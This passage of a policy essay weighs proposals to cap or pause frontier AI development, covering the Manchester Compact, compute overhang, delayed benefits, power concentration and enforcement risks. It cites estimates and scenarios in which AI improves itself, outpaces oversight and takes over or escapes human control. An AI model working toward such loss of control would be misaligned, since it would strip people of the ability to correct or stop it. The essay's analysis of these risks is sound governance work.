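Britain is the only one of these governments whose plan responds directly to recursive self-improvement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was close to a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He was relying on a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also stressed its own uncertainty.

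Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

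None of the principles is a cap. The "step in" principle could become one if the standards specified who must be able to stop a training run, at what indicator reading and how quickly. The G20 could weaken the text considerably to get American support. The Associated Press reports that the United States' AI standards center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI institute.

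| Initiative | Binding? | Threshold | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | No | None named | Left to a possible new institution |
| US–China incident channel | No binding limits announced | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding | No binding text announced | "Major military actions", undefined | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled | None yet | Checks by independent experts, details to come |

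### How far there is to go

Scher and colleagues sketch a step-by-step path to their draft agreement, beginning with a joint US–China declaration and early research on verification. The two countries would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their data centers and most powerful AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps.

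By this measure, the Shenzhen understanding is part of an opening declaration, and the incident channel is an early part of the next stage. The two governments have not announced any exchange of data center lists or any advance notice of training runs. Advance notice would be a useful next step because it doesn't require either country to slow down, and satellites could help each side check the other's largest sites.

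The timetable is a serious problem. The Manchester summit is scheduled for November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times its old level, the company will by then have made progress that would have taken about 23 months at the old pace. Todd projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research several months before the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

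Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, would rather use existing laws. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argues that the European Union and the United States could already enforce European AI law and anti-hacking laws, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end reckless behavior. Those laws don't cap AI research and would do little about a developer that works only in China, but regulators can enforce them without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

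## Could caps do more harm than good?

A cap could leave the world worse off even if Alder's and Birch's governments agreed on it and enforced it. The best-known reason is that progress could build up while the cap is in force and arrive all at once when it ends.

### Progress that builds up behind a cap

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress that governments then lift completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, creating a build-up called an overhang. Once the ban ended, developers could train much larger models straight away, and progress would be extremely rapid until capabilities were back on their old trend.

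Suppose the compute available to a leading developer grows 2.5-fold a year, and a cap holds its largest training run at today's size for three years. When the cap ends, the developer can train a model with about 16 times (2.5³) as much compute as the cap allowed.

Better algorithms would add to the jump. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute caps. It found that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The table assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year.

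| What keeps growing under the cap | Growth per year | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Chips, and algorithms at half their usual pace | 4.3-fold | 81-fold |
| Chips, and algorithms at their usual pace | 7.5-fold | 422-fold |

Growth could also be faster than this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that compute in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, chips alone would allow a 91-fold jump.

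Even the smallest of these jumps would matter. In the estimate that ChinaTalk uses for the US lead over China, 16 times as much compute corresponds to about 13 months of progress. A developer that made that much progress in a three-month training run would be moving more than four times as fast as usual.

Raising the cap gradually spreads out the jump. If the cap rises fivefold a year after the third year, while available compute keeps growing 2.5-fold, the 16-fold gap between them halves every year and closes after four years. If the cap rises only 2.5-fold a year, the gap never closes, and the largest training runs stay three years behind. But governments can control the release only if the cap ends on schedule. If a country breaks it or a new government repeals it, the whole backlog becomes available at once.

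Some of the backlog might never form, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. Estimates of the backlog vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. If the cost of compute fell 30% a year, the rate Aguirre cites, it would buy about three times as much.

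Historical evidence is limited. The essay on other technologies found no examples of an overhang, but the current AI boom may be one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text were available for training. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Stored-up resources can therefore feed very fast growth, but in this case no law had been holding AI back.

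*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that an overhang could make a pause less useful without making it harmful. If capabilities jump back to their old trend, the world has still had three more years to prepare. The pause does harm only if the jump is dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of that extra time.

Gan (2026) models this trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which adds up with each gain in capability. In his main scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

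A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model already in use is dangerous by then.

The risk falls much further, to 15%, if the developer spends the pause on safety research and then repeats its original path at the original speed. After a year of growth in compute, this takes an eighth of its chips instead of half. This gradual release leaves the other chips for customers or more safety work.

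Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. If speed also adds danger, catching up after a pause could make things worse. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that has paused larger training runs then catches up with its old trend or only resumes its old rate of progress. This question is easier to test, and data from companies that have paused could start to answer it.

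### Treatments that arrive later

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A cap that delays such cures by a year could lead to many preventable deaths.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most forceful version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the figure to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if

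(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas most caps only delay it. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save more of the people alive today than would die because of it, provided it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A five-year delay would have to cut the risk by almost 4 points.

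Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. The best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. This favors a late cap over an early one, but developers would have to stop at the right moment, which is hard if years' worth of progress happens in months.

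His calculations cover only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile.

A cap on new models would also leave existing ones in use. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organizations used AI in at least one part of their business, but in almost every type of work fewer than 10% used AI agents. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), output would probably keep growing for a while even if capability stopped improving, because the price of a given capability has fallen every year. Clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a promising drug, so a one-year cap might delay new treatments by less than a year. But scientists probably depend on the newest models more than most businesses do.

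Gan studies one kind of policy and estimates what customers would lose if it had to meet both a monthly limit on risk and a one-year limit on delay. In his scenario, the cheapest version that meets both would cost them 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two. The result depends on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

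### Who gains power from the rules

Safety rules meant to restrain large AI companies can protect them from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" when he called for a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, and they want governments to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

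A flat cap on training compute at first restricts only the largest companies, since no others can reach it. But if those companies keep models they trained earlier with more compute than the cap allows, newcomers can't legally match them until algorithms improve enough to do so within the cap.

Officials who can stop a training run might also abuse that power, such as by halting a run at a company that had criticized the government while letting a friendlier company continue. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over how officials use it, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A rule that specifies an indicator, a threshold and an end date gives officials less discretion than a general power to decide what is safe.

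An uncontrolled race could concentrate power even more. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* warns that it could leave the world under a permanent "techno-oligarchy". The AI Futures Project plan it introduces would spread compute across many countries to prevent a monopoly. The number of independent developers still near the frontier would help show whether a cap was making matters better or worse, as would whether officials' decisions to stop training followed the published readings.

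### Work that moves elsewhere

A cap may also drive research underground or into countries with looser rules, as *AI pause will likely backfire* argues. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on how much work moves and how careless the new developers are. If they create four times as much risk for the same progress, the cap increases total risk when they make more than a quarter of the progress it blocked elsewhere. If they create twice as much risk, the threshold is half.

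Nobody knows how much AI development caps would displace to other companies or countries. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta was accelerating, but this would count as displacement only if OpenAI's pause had caused it. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to reduce US companies' revenue but thinks the money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

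Research into better algorithms is much easier to hide than large training runs. After a cap takes effect, governments could watch where AI researchers take new jobs and where unexplained orders for chips come from.

### Conflict over enforcement

Inspectors will sometimes suspect the wrong site, and any false accusation could start a dispute between nuclear powers. Mistakes become much more common if inspectors have to check smaller sites, because there are more of them. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of sites, the data-center counts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite imply 3 to 13 false accusations under a cap that requires checks only above 10 megawatts, but 100 to 300 under one that requires them down to 0.1 megawatts.

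Governments might also make a deal before they can check whether the other side is complying. Jeremie Harris, whose company wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, expects a deadly AI incident to push Trump and Xi into emergency talks. He told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a formal treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist yet. Each side would have to decide on weak evidence whether the other was cheating.

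But racing can also lead to war, because a country may attack a rival that is about to pull ahead, according to ITmedia's account of the AI Futures Project's plan, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as low under an international halt, medium if governments regulate AI lightly, and high if the United States races for dominance or countries rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are judgements by supporters of a halt, and the low rating would be hard to defend if the agreement broke down.

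### Doubts about the runaway

Some researchers doubt that faster AI progress would transform society nearly as quickly as supporters of caps fear. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

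Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the experiment in which agents failed at the research behind unpublished conference papers. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the agents' work, that will be evidence against the researchers' view and an early warning.

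Some critics accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe. They want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, a central defense. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. An electricity company could, for example, keep staff who know how to run the grid without AI. Such measures would help whether or not a cap held, and they don't require China's agreement.

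Resilience works best against harm that people can recover from. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against. The slow pace of organizations could also be a weakness. If hospitals and power companies take years to change how they work, they will also take years to build their defenses, and attackers could use AI against them before those defenses are ready.

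### The case for a full halt

Others think the proposed caps are much too weak. Barnett and Scher expect AI to surpass humans in every strategically important activity before anyone knows how to control it. If they are right, a cap that only slows progress would just delay disaster. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. The resulting halt could last decades, as could the one in MIRI's draft treaty. They concede that this would be hard to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

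Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, estimates about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

The AI Futures Project's plan combines a pause with a long-lasting cap. In its scenario, the United States and China stop developing new models in 2029 but keep using existing ones. From 2030 they hold AI at the level of top human experts, and from 2040 they relax the limits in stages as safety research succeeds. AI still does about 85% of all work by 2035 in this scenario, so the plan's supporters think AI can be limited without giving up most of its benefits.

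Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. In reply, thezvi asks whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, which would remove the first objection. The third is harder to settle. A halt lasting decades would waste an enormous amount if a year or two of extra research is enough to make AI safe, but a short delay would achieve very little if nobody can make superintelligence safe in that time.

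A long halt would also be the most dangerous cap to break. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year during the halt, about 9,500 times as much would be available after ten years. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chip production and research into better algorithms to prevent such a buildup, but these restrictions make the agreement more intrusive and harder to enforce.

### Which objections depend on the design

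Any cap that slows AI delays some of AI's benefits and gives developers it doesn't cover a chance to catch up. The other problems depend much more on what the cap limits and who enforces it. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Problem | Cap on training compute | Waiting period | Full international halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-up progress | Large if the cap ends suddenly | Small, since research continues | Very large if it breaks, unless chips and research are limited too |
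| Delayed benefits | Moderate, since existing models stay in use | Small | Large |
| Concentration of power | Depends on exemptions and existing models | Limited, unless officials can extend the wait freely | A few governments decide for everyone |
| Displacement | Large if only one country adopts it | Small | Mostly to secret projects |
| Conflict | Low within one country, higher between countries | Low within one country | High if members suspect cheating |

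Even the waiting period, which looks safest partly because it changes so little, can backfire. Gan models a stricter version that requires developers to always use older models for their research, so they take up to a year longer to reach each level of capability. If safety researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, because it adds the most time late in development, when the models in use are most dangerous.
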